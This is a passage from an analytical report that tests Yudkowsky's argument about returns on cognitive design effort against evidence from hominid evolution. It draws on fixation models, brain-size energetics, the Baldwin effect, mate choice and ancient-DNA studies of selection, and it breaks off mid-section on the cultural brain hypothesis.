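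The loophole extends beyond sexual selection to any contest, because the reward depends on doing better than the other contestants, and a narrow win may be worth as much as a wide one. *The stagnation paradox* gives an example from bacteria, which don't choose mates. In the long-term evolution experiment, biologists have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing in flasks since the late 1980s. The bacteria have kept gaining fitness, but when the experimenters grew the evolved populations and their ancestor separately under the standard conditions, the evolved populations produced fewer cells, partly because the cells had become larger. Hominids competing for food, allies or rank could likewise have gained fitness over one another for a long time without equal gains in general ability.

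Yudkowsky thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to find diminishing returns in it. That would be a reasonable description if the only explanation were runaway sexual selection that happened to grow just as cognitive returns fell. But competition within groups, which is common among social animals, could also have raised the reward for small cognitive gains.

### Fewer useful mutations

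Returns to design effort could also fall because useful mutations become rarer, even if each one remains just as valuable. In the formula 2ks², k would fall. If k falls to a tenth of its earlier value, progress takes ten times as long, but each mutation that spreads can still have an advantage of 3% and take 875 generations to reach fixation. The formulas for fixation therefore can't rule this out. It would appear only as longer intervals between equal gains, so we would again have to decide which gains were equal.

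The long-term experiment with *E. coli* shows that returns to selection under nearly constant conditions can fall a long way without evolution stopping. *Epistasis and evolution* reports that the bacteria's fitness gains slowed dramatically over tens of thousands of generations, and in a similar way across the populations. One possible cause is that the same mutation often helps a fit strain less than an unfit one. Yet *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations. Twenty years earlier, a biologist might have expected them to reach peak fitness within a few thousand generations.

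Returns for hominids need not have fallen as they did for the bacteria, because hominids faced many new environments while the bacteria adapted to a single simple one in a flask. The experiment also measures fitness, which may not track ability. Still, continued evolution isn't enough to show that returns stayed steady.

### Change without fixation

Traits such as height and brain size depend on very many genes, and most of the relevant variants are already present in the population. Selection can change the average by making many of these variants slightly more common. The argument about mutations assumes instead that hominids became cleverer by acquiring new mutations one at a time, each of which spread to everyone.

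*Polygenic adaptation* distinguishes "sweeps", in which one variant goes from rare to common, from "shifts", in which many variants each change a little in frequency. The mathematical model in *Rapid Evolutionary Adaptation in Response to Selection on Quantitative Traits* produces mostly small to moderate shifts when each gene has a small effect, and can produce sweeps when the effects are large. Hayward, Sella and Coop (2022), in *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment*, report that sweeps by new or initially rare mutations of large effect seem to have been rare in humans for at least the last 500,000 years or so. The clear examples in *Signatures of natural selection on genetic variants affecting complex human traits* concern resistance to malaria, the digestion of milk, skin colour, and life at high altitude or in humid places, and none concerns thinking.

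The average brain can grow substantially without any gene variant coming close to fixation. Suppose 1,000 genes affect brain size, and each has a variant that adds 5 cubic centimetres per copy and makes up half the copies of that gene in the population. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so if every variant rises from 50% to 51%, the average brain grows by 100 cubic centimetres.

Average brain size could grow by 100 cubic centimetres very quickly. The simplest version of the model that Hayward and colleagues use adds up the effects of all the genes, and in this example it gives a standard deviation of about 112 cubic centimetres. Suppose a brain one standard deviation above average brings just 1% more children. The advantage of any single variant is then only about 0.045%. A new mutation with that advantage, in a population of 500,000, would need about 59,000 generations to reach fixation,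 or well over a million years. But all the variants together would add the 100 cubic centimetres in about ninety generations, which is less than two thousand years.

Breeding experiments confirm that brains can change this way. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) describes how biologists bred three groups of 75 pairs of guppies and then weighed the parents' brains. They bred one line from the offspring of the quarter with the largest brains and another from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. After two generations, the lines' brain sizes relative to body size differed by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males. New mutations cannot arise and spread through a population that quickly, so the breeders must have been selecting among variants that the fish already had. By the fifth generation, according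 to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

It is less certain that the larger brains made the fish cleverer. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) say that large-brained females did better in a learning task, and defend this reading against Healy and Rowe's criticism. In a later test, where the fish had to keep relearning which choice brought a reward, brain size did not predict their learning strategies.

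These results weaken the argument as Yudkowsky states it. A trait can evolve quickly even when the benefit of a single variant is far too small for that variant to reach fixation as a new mutation in the time available. But the trait as a whole must still lead to more children, or selection would not favour it. His lower limit therefore applies to the benefit of being somewhat cleverer, rather than to the benefit of each mutation. He may also be right about abilities that need entirely new genetic machinery, since selection cannot make a variant more common before it exists.

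In the example, selection would add the 400 cubic centimetres between a typical *Homo erectus* and a typical *Homo sapiens* in well under ten thousand years, though the real increase took over a million. Hayward and colleagues point out that selection usually keeps a trait near its current best value, which shifts only now and then. A larger brain needs more food, so it isn't always better. If brain size followed a slowly moving optimum, the time an increase took depends on how fast the optimum moved, and may be weak evidence of how hard a better brain was to find.

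### What if selection for intelligence grew stronger?

Time measures design effort only if selection on intelligence stayed about equally strong. Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly became stronger, because humans compete over who has the better brain much more than scorpions do, which may compete over armour. The total selection a species can undergo is limited, but a larger share of it can act on one feature. He considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared.

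The record could show a steady rise in ability over time even if returns to design effort were falling. Suppose the two steps brought equal gains and lasted 2.2 million and 1.7 million years. The table gives this report's own calculation of how much stronger selection for intelligence would have had to be during the second step.

| Effort needed for the second step, relative to the first | Strength of selection needed, relative to the first |
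|---|---|
| the same | 1.3 times |
| twice as much | 2.6 times |
| ten times as much | 13 times |
| a thousand times as much | about 1,300 times |

Yudkowsky asks why human brains look so much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, without the new organs one might have expected, if selection on them was so intense. He answers that evolution has to make many changes in order, because a mutation that depends on earlier ones must wait until they are common. At 875 generations each, about 97 such mutations could spread one after another between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each gave an advantage of 0.1%, there would be time for three. Stronger selection shortens each wait and lets more unrelated improvements spread at once, but dependent mutations still have to wait. The similarity of the brains is therefore consistent with either weak or strong selection.

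He then argues that stronger selection still doesn't leave much room for falling returns. It might mean that humans are vastly cleverer than chimpanzees simply because they went through much more selection, with steady returns. He rules out the combination of a small difference in intelligence, a great deal of selection and very small benefits from each mutation, because mutations with such small benefits would mostly have disappeared. He was "shocked" when the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues claimed in 2007 that human genetic change had become a hundred times faster since farming began. Even if that were true, he says, the cognitive returns from each mutation could not have fallen much.

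That last step doesn't follow, because it infers cognitive returns from fitness returns. When selection for intelligence grows stronger, the same gain in thinking leads to more additional children. If selection becomes ten times stronger while each mutation improves thinking by only a tenth as much, the selection coefficient s stays the same, and the mutations spread as easily as before even though the cognitive return has fallen. Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to think the two changes did not offset each other, because the fixation formulas don't provide one.

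Yudkowsky says that hominid progress may have sped up only because selection grew stronger, so we cannot conclude that better brains became easier to improve. The same uncertainty also weakens his case against falling returns. If each equal step takes twice the effort of the one before, returns follow a logarithmic curve, the kind that leads to a fizzle. Selection would have had to become only 2.6 times stronger to hide this doubling over the two steps in the fossil record, but about five hundred times stronger to hide it over ten such steps in equal times. A longer series of comparable gains would therefore be a much better test.

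## What does the growth of the brain show about returns on size?

Fossils provide one long series of measurements that bears on intelligence, the volume of the braincase, which has tripled since *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky thinks this ratio alone shows very little about the returns on brain size, because he attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning the way a brain is wired and what its circuits compute. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time, since strong selection can alter the size of an organ quickly. He draws his conclusions instead from the fact that brains grew while their wiring was improving.

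### Energy for the brain or for the rest of the body

A sensible company moves money from advertising to staff if the next pound would earn more there. Economists call the return on the next unit spent the marginal return. As the company moves money, the marginal return on staff falls and the marginal return on advertising rises, until the two are about equal.

Yudkowsky applies this to ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. Suppose one more unit of energy would bring 0.2% more surviving offspring if it went to the immune system and 0.1% more if it went to the brain. Mutations that shift energy to the immune system would then spread until the two returns were about equal. So in a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy used by the brain should add about as much fitness as the last unit used anywhere else in the body.

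The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. The brain could shrink and free the saved energy for the rest of the body, or it could use that energy, and perhaps more, for extra thinking. Yudkowsky expects it to shrink if the fitness returns on cognition have run out. For example, an animal that already outwits every deer it hunts may gain no more offspring from extra thinking. He also expects it to shrink if extra neurons add very little thinking, perhaps because one part of the brain scales badly and limits the rest.

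Hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that neither return was falling sharply. He argues that better algorithms must have made further brain tissue worth more. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865, when he noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal because they made coal worth using for more purposes.

This report's own model, described here, can show how steeply returns can fall before the brain stops growing. A brain that uses E units of energy with efficiency e does C = eE units of cognitive work. The work brings a fitness benefit V(C), but each unit of energy the brain uses lowers fitness by a fixed amount, c, because the rest of the body goes without it. Under selection, the brain's energy use settles where the next unit would add as much fitness as it takes away, so eV′(eE) = c. The brain starts at 20 units, and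 the mutation raises its efficiency by a factor of 20/19. Each formula for the benefit has a constant multiplier, which doesn't affect the results.

| Fitness benefit of cognitive work | Energy the brain uses afterwards | Increase in cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed need, with no benefit beyond it | 19.0 | none |
| V = −1/C | 19.5 | 2.6% |
| V = ln C | 20.0 | 5.3% |
| V = √C | 21.1 | 10.8% |

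A more efficient brain shrinks if the benefit levels off faster than a logarithm, and grows if it levels off more slowly. Returns are still falling in the bottom row, where doubling the benefit takes four times the work. The growth of hominid brains is therefore evidence against steeply falling returns, but it doesn't show that returns were steady.

The brain could also have grown for reasons other than better wiring. On the bottom row, the best size for the brain is proportional to e/c². If food becomes easier to get and using a unit of energy reduces fitness by half as much, the brain should grow to four times its size with no change in wiring. Stronger selection for intelligence would have a similar effect. So Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that better algorithms must have raised the return on brain tissue. The growth shows only that the fitness gained from extra tissue rose relative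 to the fitness lost by supporting it.

A change in the food supply is a plausible explanation for the brain's growth. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* mentions researchers who think the brain could have expanded only after the hominid diet improved. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) argue that the largest apes don't have the largest brains because an ape cannot feed both a very large body and a very large number of neurons.

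### What threefold growth rules out

Yudkowsky remembers several people dismissing superhuman AI because they thought equal gains in cognition require exponentially more hardware, though he did not keep the references. The hominid record is good evidence against this, since the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size in addition to millions of years of algorithmic improvement.

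The reply is strongest against the claim that each gain requires a large multiple of the hardware. If each gain took ten times the hardware, a threefold increase would provide about half of one gain, and five gains would require a brain 100,000 times as large. If each gain took only twice the hardware, a threefold increase would provide about 1.6 gains. Someone could also claim that hardware needs rise exponentially when the wiring stays the same, and that hominids avoided this because their wiring improved. Fossil evidence can't rule this out, because wiring and size changed together.

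For the same reason, the growth of the brain doesn't give a returns curve for size alone. The model above can show how much the growth leaves undetermined. Let the benefit be V = C^p, where a smaller p means returns fall more steeply, and suppose better wiring was the only cause of the threefold growth.

| p | Improvement in wiring needed to triple the brain | Resulting increase in cognitive work |
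|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9 times | 27 times |
| 1/2 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |

The same skulls fit all three rows, and the model has already assumed that cognitive work is proportional to the amount of tissue.

Comparing living people comes closer to holding the brain's wiring constant. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, so size would account for about 9% of the variation in IQ. Even this link may not be causal, because good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could increase both brain size and IQ. He adds that a brain 25% larger than average cannot by itself produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. John von Neumann's abilities did not seem to require a brain even twice the usual size.

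### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The average human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the introduction to MIRI's 2014 interview with her, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans.

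The human brain is unusually large, but its proportions are typical of a primate. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel 2009) describes it as "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues 2014) reports that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, also has the expected share of those neurons, and some other primates have a higher share. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel 2012) extends the comparison to energy use. If human neurons use about as much energy as other primates' neurons, then any gain in efficiency must have come from getting more thinking out of each one.

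Herculano-Houzel has suggested that human abilities may simply reflect the number of neurons. If she is right, Yudkowsky credits algorithms too much, and the return on size was large, since three times the neurons in much the same arrangement made the difference between an ape and a human. But a neuron count leaves out how the neurons are connected. According to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway considers reorganisation at least as important as the increase in size. *Homo floresiensis* supports his view. Its brain was about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

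Yudkowsky credits algorithms because he thinks evolution would have enlarged the brain quickly if only its size had to change. The guppy experiments confirm that brain size can change quickly, and *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to a few genetic regulators that keep it growing at a foetal rate into early infancy. But if brain size followed a slowly moving optimum, its slow growth over two million years could have depended on improvements in either wiring or food.

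### Modelling what a larger brain was for

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a model that includes these costs. In the model, females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns and stores skills, which the females use to gain energy by solving four kinds of problem: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing in pairs. González-Forero and Gardner took the energy costs of tissue from measurements, then searched every mixture of problems for those that produced the brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species.

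For *Homo sapiens*, the best mixture was about 60% solitary problems, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with 1.31 in the data. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own. Competition sometimes set off arms races, but these collapsed when large-brained rivals made food so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile.

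In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when the returns on skill fell slowly, so that a young female who already knew a lot still became much better at getting food as she learned more. When the returns fell steeply, brains stayed smaller. This agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion that fitness returns did not fall sharply, and the model includes no improvement in the brain's wiring. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the returns up by giving young learners more to learn.

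The model cannot measure the cognitive return on size, though. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the model's assumptions make an adult's skill proportional to brain mass. Doubling brain mass therefore doubles skill by assumption, and the model can test only the value of that skill.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, traced evolution step by step in a later version of the model and found no direct selection for brain size. Selection acted only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which sets fertility in the model, and brains grew because mutations that increased follicle number tended to increase brain size too. This challenges the marginal-energy argument itself, but less than it seems to, because the model holds survival constant and lets fertility depend on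 follicles alone, so it could not have shown direct selection for anything else. A brain could still affect fertility indirectly, through the energy its skills brought in, and when this effect is included, selection usually favoured larger brains early on.

At the human end, however, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that slightly smaller brains would have brought slightly more offspring, but brains did not shrink. In their model, genes control how energy is divided during growth, and no available change in that division would have both reduced the brain and raised fertility. Marginal returns may therefore stay unequal even when evolution has reached equilibrium. This finding is only as reliable as the model, which has a mixed record. Its trajectory for *Homo sapiens* fits the fossils fairly well, but its Neanderthals reach full brain size far too early, and the brain mass of its *Homo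 habilis*, an early species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the growth.

### Growth within species

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) asked in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* whether brains grew mainly during the lifetime of each species or in jumps when new species appeared. They collected 285 braincase volumes and 431 estimates of body mass. Many skulls had no matching body mass or certain date, so they filled the gaps with random draws from the plausible range and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different possible family tree.

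Brains grew over time within species, and differences in body mass within a species did not explain the growth. After allowing for body mass, the team found no separate trend from one species to the next. Growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had likewise found that a model with accelerating growth fitted hominid brains best. By contrast, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* emphasises long periods in which brains hardly changed, and argues that processes within species would have produced a smoother record.

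If Püschel and colleagues are right, selection for larger brains was stronger in some species than in others, which makes elapsed time a questionable measure of design effort. They also note that the acceleration fits theories in which brains and some other trait, such as language or technology, promoted each other's growth.

Yudkowsky describes a similar feedback between size and wiring. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves every process by 1% is worth buying for a company worth a billion dollars, but not for one worth ten million. Similarly, larger brains and better algorithms each make the other more valuable. Like other feedback among the products of selection, this would bend the returns curve upward without creating a reinvestment loop. For the same reason, he thinks a machine might go from fizzle to explosion just by running on far more computers, but he sees little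 way to estimate how likely that is.

### Why did brains stop growing?

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the average *Homo sapiens* brain measured 1,499 cubic centimetres in the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and has shrunk since. Brains would have stopped growing if extra tissue no longer added to intelligence, but also if it still did and its drawbacks outweighed the benefit.

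Difficult childbirth is the best-known disadvantage of a larger brain. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and Yudkowsky accepts that this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size. He doubts that it set the present size exactly, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, some late Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres. Yudkowsky concludes that recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains.

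However, survivors with large heads don't show that large heads are safe. If a slightly larger head caused one extra death in every hundred births, that would cancel a 1% advantage from better thinking, even though the other ninety-nine births would seem to show that head size had no limit.

The other main drawback of a larger brain is the energy it would need. If each gram used as much energy as it does now, a brain three times as large would use 60% of the energy the body uses today, so a person would need 40% more food to keep the rest of the body as it is. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that brain growth already seems to delay the growth of the body, which keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes.

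Extra thinking may also have stopped leading to extra children. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. A brain can also shrink while its owner thinks as well as before, or better. In the second row of the first table, the brain used 2.5% less energy and did 2.6% more work. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that the brain's wiring has kept improving in recent human evolution and that the energy saved has gone to the rest of the body.

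## Did smarter hominids change how selection worked on them?

Yudkowsky's reading of the record requires that natural selection acted on hominids from outside, at a roughly steady rate. Hominids could not edit their own genes, but they could affect selection in other ways. They could choose clever mates, find enough food to raise larger families, or teach so many skills that a good memory was more useful to their grandchildren than it had been to them.

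Yudkowsky concedes part of this in 2013, while explaining why chimpanzees never caught up. He writes that cognitive improvements might have increased the selection pressure on intelligence, "creating a positive feedback effect in hominid evolution". He offers this only as speculation, but he accepts that stronger selection would make the rise in ability over time steeper. He would be surprised if ability rose as steeply when plotted against total selection.

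If the feedback was real, hominid evolution was a partial loop, in which smarter hominids made selection supply improvements faster.

### What a hidden loop does to the curve

Suppose a father teaching his daughter to read enjoys the lessons more as she improves, so he lets them run longer. She may progress at a steady rate from day to day even though she learns less from each hour than she used to. Someone who thought every lesson lasted an hour would wrongly conclude that the returns to an hour of teaching were steady.

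The same mistake is possible with hominids. Suppose capability is the square root of total design effort, I = √W. Going from a capability of 1 to 2 takes 3 units of effort, and going from 2 to 3 takes 5. If effort is supplied at a rate equal to capability, it averages 1.5 units per unit of time during the first step and 2.5 during the second. Both steps take two units of time, so the record is a straight line even though the second step needed two-thirds more effort.

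The size of the error depends on the strength of the feedback, which this report models with its own generalization. Let capability be I = W^a, as before, and let effort accumulate at the rate dW/dt = I^b. There is no feedback when b is 0, and selection on intelligence doubles whenever capability doubles when b is 1. If capability grows over time as t^m, overlooking the feedback gives a = m, but the true value is a = m/(1 + mb). The table shows the result for a straight-line record, where m = 1.

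| Feedback (b) | Increase in selection while capability triples | True value of a | Total effort needed to double capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 1/4 | 1.3 times | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| 1/2 | 1.7 times | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3 times | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 0.33 | 8 times |

Using the top row when b was actually 1 would therefore turn a forecast of linear growth into one of exponential growth. An accelerating record allows for higher returns, but if capability grew as the square of time and b was 1, then a would be 2/3, so returns would still have been falling.

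Feedback of this form can't make a logarithmic curve look like a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, capability rises linearly only if the supply of effort grows exponentially with capability, and no fixed value of b can sustain that growth.

### Can learning guide genetic evolution?

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn can influence which genes spread, even though learning doesn't change the genes they pass on. An animal with only some of the genes for a useful ability may be able to learn the rest of the ability, and so survive and have young. Later generations can then add the missing genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

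Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case in which each organism's brain had 20 possible connections and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was useful. A nearly correct arrangement was no better than a completely wrong one. Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. A "1" made the connection, a "0" left it out, and a "?" installed a switch that the organism could set for itself.

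Each generation had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half the genes were "?", a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. Each organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and kept the good arrangement if it found it. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it was likely to have, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never succeeded.

An organism with even one wrong fixed gene could never succeed, but about three of the first thousand would have had none. The table gives this report's own calculation of how an organism with no wrong fixed genes would fare.

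| Connections left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost certain | 19.4 |
| 0 | certain | 20 |

Without learning, every row but the last would have a fitness of 1, so selection could not favor one organism over another until one had all 20 genes right. With learning, each additional correct gene brings more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan's population found the good arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, and never did so when they removed learning. Without learning, even an organism with all 20 correct genes could not have founded a successful line, because mating would have broken up the combination.

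"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) concludes that one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism. This comes close to a reinvestment loop, because the organisms do some of evolution's searching themselves, and a species that learned better would seem to help natural selection more.

But better learning can also slow genetic evolution. In the table, replacing the last five switches with correct genes raises fitness by only 3%, because the organism would have learned the settings quickly anyway. If it could make 100,000 tries instead of 1,000, the same five genes would raise fitness by only 0.03%. The more easily an animal can make up for a missing gene by learning, the less selection favours the gene. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes this trade-off in simulated networks, whose genes evolved fastest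 with an intermediate amount of learning and slowly with none or too much. It also points out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms guessed at random, which is not quite learning.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that would be extremely difficult for evolution alone, and they say the effect matters only for such problems. If small genetic changes already bring small benefits, learning adds little. An organism must also be able to recognize success, and that ability has to evolve first.

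The Baldwin effect changes which genes selection favours, and how strongly, but it does not make mutation or recombination more likely to produce useful variants. Apes were also good learners long before hominids existed, so much of the benefit would have been present from the beginning of the hominid record. The partial loop in the model above would require the benefit from learning to keep increasing as hominids became cleverer, and the simulation suggests that it could just as easily have shrunk.

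### Choosing clever mates

A hominid who chooses a mate for his intelligence is acting somewhat like the guppy breeders who picked fish with large brains. She affects which mutations get passed on, though not which ones occur. If smarter hominids were better at recognizing intelligence, each generation would have selected for it more accurately than the last. This differs from the runaway sexual selection that Yudkowsky considered, because here the hominids choosing mates become better judges of intelligence.

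Brain size may affect how animals choose mates. In *Female brain size affects the assessment of male attractiveness during mate choice*, Corral-López, Bloch and colleagues (2017) gave females from the large-brained and small-brained guppy lines a choice between two males. Large-brained and ordinary females strongly preferred males with the colours that usually attract guppies, but small-brained females showed no preference. The team tested the females' colour vision and found no difference that would explain this, so the small-brained females probably had more trouble judging what they saw.

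The guppies, though, were judging colour, not intelligence. Better judges of colour make males more colourful, but this doesn't produce better judges. There would be a feedback loop only if the choosers favoured the same ability they used to choose. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that human ancestors did prefer clever and entertaining partners, and that this preference drove much of the brain's growth.

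Better judgement in choosing mates can strengthen selection only up to a limit. For this report's own illustrative calculation, suppose a chooser sees a suitor's true ability plus an error, and the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of ability. The correlation between what she sees and his true ability is then 0.45. If she halves her error, the correlation rises to 0.71, and selection on true ability becomes 1.6 times as strong as it was at first. If she makes no errors, it becomes 2.2 times as strong, and greater intelligence can't increase it further. Choosers who started out as worse judges would have more room to improve, but they would also reach a limit.

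Hominids could also have come to care more about intelligence in a mate as they got smarter, which would avoid this limit. In *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence*, Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi (2018) asked 383 adults to rate possible partners of different intelligence. On average, people preferred a partner brighter than 90% of the population to one brighter than 99%, and people who scored higher on intelligence tests were not more attracted to intelligence. Questionnaire ratings are weak evidence about hominids a million years ago, but these ratings don't support the idea that people want more intelligence in a mate as they become more intelligent themselves.

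Mate choice changes the intensity of selection, and it may also change what selection favours, since charm and problem-solving are different skills. Its effect could have been strong at times, but it is unlikely to have produced feedback that kept growing in proportion to capability.

### More people and more mutations

A larger population has more births, and every birth brings new mutations. If cleverness helped hominids find food and their numbers grew, useful mutations would have occurred more often. Hawks, in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, traces the idea to Darwin, who noticed that breeders with large herds were more likely to find the variations they wanted.

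Unlike mate choice, a larger population would have sped up the search for useful mutations. With a hundred times as many people, a useful mutation occurs a hundred times as often. Each copy still has the same chance of spreading, though it takes somewhat longer. By the formula for fixation, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 614 generations to spread through 10,000 individuals and 921 through a million.

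John Hawks and colleagues looked for this effect in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the study that shocked Yudkowsky. They used DNA from living people with West African, northern European and East Asian ancestry. When a variant spreads quickly, it carries a long stretch of the surrounding DNA with it, because recombination hasn't had time to break it up. The stretch's length also shows roughly how long ago the variant began to spread. The team looked for variants carried by 22% to 78% of the chromosomes in a sample, and found more than 3,000 that appeared to be under selection in the African sample, more than 2,800 in the European sample and more than 2,300 in the East Asian one.

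Hawks and colleagues then asked what would follow if selection had always worked this fast. As Hawks explains, the rate implied about one new fixed variant every two years. The human and chimpanzee lineages have had a combined 12 million years or so of separate evolution, so there should be about 6 million such differences. But the proteins of the two species differ at only about 40,000 places, and selection may have caused only a third of those. After allowing for changes outside the proteins, Hawks and colleagues concluded that adaptive evolution had recently become about a hundred times faster. The human population had grown more than a hundredfold, and farming, cities and new diseases had created new selection pressures.

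Ancient DNA has since allowed a more direct test, because researchers can see how common a variant was at different dates. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East from the last 18,000 years. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 independent places in the genome where they were at least 99% confident of selection, and estimated at least 3,800 in all. At the 479 places, the favored variant typically had an advantage of 0.86%.

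Hawks's *How human evolution has been speeding up* treats this result as confirmation of the 2007 model, and so does the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. Akbari and colleagues are more careful. They agree that if so many variants had always been under such strong selection, human populations would have many more fixed genetic differences than they do. But they write that the simplest explanation is that selection on any one variant changes in strength and direction over time, so few variants ever reach fixation. Their second explanation is that selection did become stronger as people's ways of life changed. They have some evidence for this, since selection on immune, heart and metabolic traits was more intense in the Bronze Age than before farming.

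The findings give less support to the idea that extra mutations caused the speed-up. Akbari and colleagues say that at most a third of their variants fit the pattern of a new mutation that selection favoured from the start. Most of the others had been in the population for a long time before selection favoured them. Schrider and Kern (2017) also concluded, in *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, that most recent human adaptation used variants that were already present. Migration can supply variation too. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* describes how mixing between populations introduces useful variants that are already fairly common, so they don't have to build up from a single copy.

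It is also unclear how many of the weaker signals will be confirmed. Five earlier studies had reported selection at 38 places in the genome outside the main group of immune genes, and only 18 of these passed the new test. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 clear signals. They agree that selection on many variants has changed over time. But even in Europe, where they had the most data, their method would detect a variant with a 2% advantage only about half the time, so they can't confirm or rule out most of the weaker signals.

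The argument about intelligence depends more on which traits selection favoured than on how many variants it affected. The individual variants that Akbari and colleagues found were especially likely to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but no more likely than chance to affect mental or nervous-system traits. When they added up very many small effects, however, they found that variants that go with higher scores on intelligence tests today had become more common, enough to raise the average genetic score by 0.74 standard deviations in ten thousand years.

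They warn against interpreting this as selection for intelligence. There are no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age, and many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of diabetes, which may be what selection favoured. Most of the increase also happened more than 2,000 years ago. If population growth had driven the increase, it should have been strongest in the last 2,000 years, when there were far more people than ever before.

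The human population grew too late to affect most of the hominid record. It began to rise quickly only about 50,000 years ago, when brains had already reached their modern size. Human genetic variation is consistent with a breeding population of only about 10,000 for most of the last million years. So although a larger population did change how selection worked, it can't explain an increase in design effort between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*.

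### Brains as storage for culture

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues suggest that brains grew because they could store useful knowledge, whether an animal worked it out alone or learned it from others. As a group's knowledge increased, its members had more to learn, so a bigger brain brought a bigger advantage. Bigger brains then allowed the group to accumulate more knowledge.

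They tested whether this could work with a simulation of many small groups. Each individual inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Brain size limited how much an individual could know. A bigger brain raised the risk of death, because brains are a burden on the body, but knowledge lowered it. Groups that knew more could also support more members. The simulation then let these traits evolve.

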